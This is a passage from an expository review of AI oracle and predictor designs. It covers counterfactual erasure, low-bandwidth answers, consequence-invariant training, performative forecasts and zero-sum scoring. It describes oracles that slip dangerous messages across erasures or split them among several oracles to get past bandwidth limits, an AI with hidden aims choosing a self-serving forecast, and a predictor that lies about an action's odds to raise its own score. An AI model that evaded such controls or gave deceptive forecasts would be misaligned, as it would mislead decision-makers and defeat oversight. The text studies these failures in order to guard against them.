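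This is difficult because the oracle must predict the other AI's choice in detail, the answer must be long enough to carry something dangerous, and the other AI must be willing to spend effort in its own world to gain influence in a world where the erasure did not happen. There is very little danger of this when an oracle forecasts next quarter's profit as a single number, and more when it writes long texts about events decades ahead.

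The precautions are to ask about the near future and to restrict the answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, can choose only from a list of answers that its operators consider safe. They warn that splitting a long answer between oracles undoes this restriction, since two oracles limited to five bits each could together deliver a ten-bit message. Operators could also stop using all oracles for 30 days after erasing the answer to a 30-day question. This would prevent a message from passing back through a chain of oracles and would also enforce the rule against asking a question a second time.

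### Predictors that get no feedback from their own answers

Some recent proposals try to remove the incentive without erasing anything. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes Scientist AI, a system meant to explain and predict the world without having goals in it. Users could ask how likely an event is if the AI's answer has no influence, for instance because someone deletes it immediately. But if that assumption contradicts the training data, the probability is undefined and any answer may look valid. The proposal therefore adds a second copy, which predicts whether revealing the first copy's answer would cause harm but cannot change the answer.

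*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops the training side of this idea. Its predictor learns from a fixed dataset, and the training must be "consequence-invariant", meaning that the effects of the predictor's deployed answers never influence which predictor the training produces. For example, developers may not choose between two versions by checking which made more accurate forecasts after release. They may add later events to a larger dataset for a future predictor, but only as ordinary observations, not as a reward.

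The predictor can still estimate the effects of its answers. Bengio and colleagues treat publishing an answer as an intervention, so the predictor can handle "what will the profit be if I publish 6?" like any other question about the world. A separate program then selects which answer to release, using written criteria that people can inspect, and withholds an answer if the predicted risk of harm is too high.

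The main theorem of Bengio and colleagues limits the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor to at most C · R. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those with about the same training loss, before training favours any of them, and C is the most by which training can multiply that share. For illustration, if one predictor in a million were dangerous and training could multiply the share by at most 100, the probability would be at most one in 10,000. They argue that R is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and that C is small because nothing in the training rewards such errors. They do not measure either quantity, and the theorem does not cover honest mistakes or misuse by people.

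Compared with erasure, this approach deals more directly with what training may produce, since it also bars selection between versions. But without erasures, the predictor never sees what happens when its answers are withheld and has to infer this from other data, which is Holtman's problem again. If developers later add records in which people had read the earlier answers, the new predictor must also work out how much those answers affected what happened next.

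### Questions asked in order to act

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, objects that a counterfactual answer describes the wrong world. It assumes that nobody will read it, but someone who asks an oracle a question intends to read the answer.

In Heitzig's example, a founder asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed. Investors will also see the answer, and it affects how much money they provide and how hard everyone works. In the numerical version, the chance of success is 40% if the oracle gives no information, so a counterfactual oracle would answer 40%. After people read that figure, the chance falls to 31%.

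An oracle could look for a self-consistent forecast instead. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* recounts how Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate public forecasts of the economy were generally impossible, and how Grunberg and Modigliani proved in 1954 that forecasts can influence events and still come true. But there may be several such forecasts, as in Heitzig's example, where 10%, 80% and 90% would each be correct if announced. An oracle that picks one of them is deciding the founder's future, and a system with hidden aims could pick the one that serves those aims.

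Heitzig therefore proposes that the oracle report a set of values, using a rule fixed in advance. The set must contain the outcome that follows its announcement, whether readers act on the whole set or narrow it down and act on part of it. The rule selects the smallest such set that contains only values these readings could produce. For many simple questions, if the answer has to be an interval, it runs from the outcome if nobody reads the answer to the self-consistent forecast that repeated asking would reach. For the company due to earn 6, the interval is 6 to 10.5, provided that investors react no more extremely to the range than to the figures within it.

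In the startup example, this rule gives values between 10% and 40% and leaves out the two optimistic forecasts. A variant that includes every self-consistent forecast gives 10% to 90%. These answers leave the oracle no discretion, but a founder may not find them very helpful. The method also requires an estimate of how people would react to every possible answer, but only the answer the oracle gives produces data.

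Heitzig's objection is right about forecasts that people take at face value, but it is weaker when readers know what the number means. As Holtman notes, people who ask about future risks want the forecast to help prevent what it predicts.

Operators can also record what happens after people read the answers, as long as they keep those results out of the oracle's training. In the company experiment, they would find that profits were 30% above the forecasts. They could then privately adjust a forecast from 6 to 7.8. If they published the adjusted forecast, investors would react to it and the profit would rise to 8.88.

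Erasure works poorly for questions about what to do. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The oracle has an incentive to answer accurately only if someone tries the treatment after an erasure, without having seen the answer, because otherwise there is no outcome to score.

In such cases, it is better to ask what will happen under each available action. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) illustrates this with a simplified epidemic. Officials impose social distancing if the forecast probability of a large wave is above 50%, and distancing always prevents the wave. A forecast above 50% therefore leads to no wave, and any other forecast leads to one, so no single forecast can be correct. But a forecast that there will be a wave without distancing and none with it is correct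 whatever officials do.

Forecasts of this kind bring back an incentive to manipulate, because only the forecast for the chosen action can be scored. Hudson repeats an example by Othman and Sandholm in which the first of two actions succeeds half the time and the second a quarter of the time. The decision-maker takes whichever action has the higher forecast, and the predictor's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. If the predictor is honest, she takes the first action, and the expected score is −0.69. If it falsely gives the first action a 20% chance, she takes the second, which halves her chance of success but raises the expected score to −0.56 because its results are easier to predict.

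Hudson's zero-sum score removes this incentive. Each predictor's score is its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others, so steering the decision-maker towards a more predictable action helps its rivals as much as itself. Hudson proves that if two or more predictors compete this way and all know the true probabilities, they will lead the decision-maker to the best action.

Erasure could remove the incentive too. After an erasure, the decision-maker chooses without seeing any forecasts, so a dishonest forecast about one action cannot change which forecast is scored. The predictor then scores best by giving honest forecasts for every action she might take unaided. But if she would never take the first action without advice, the predictor gets no feedback on it, so training never corrects the forecast she most needs.
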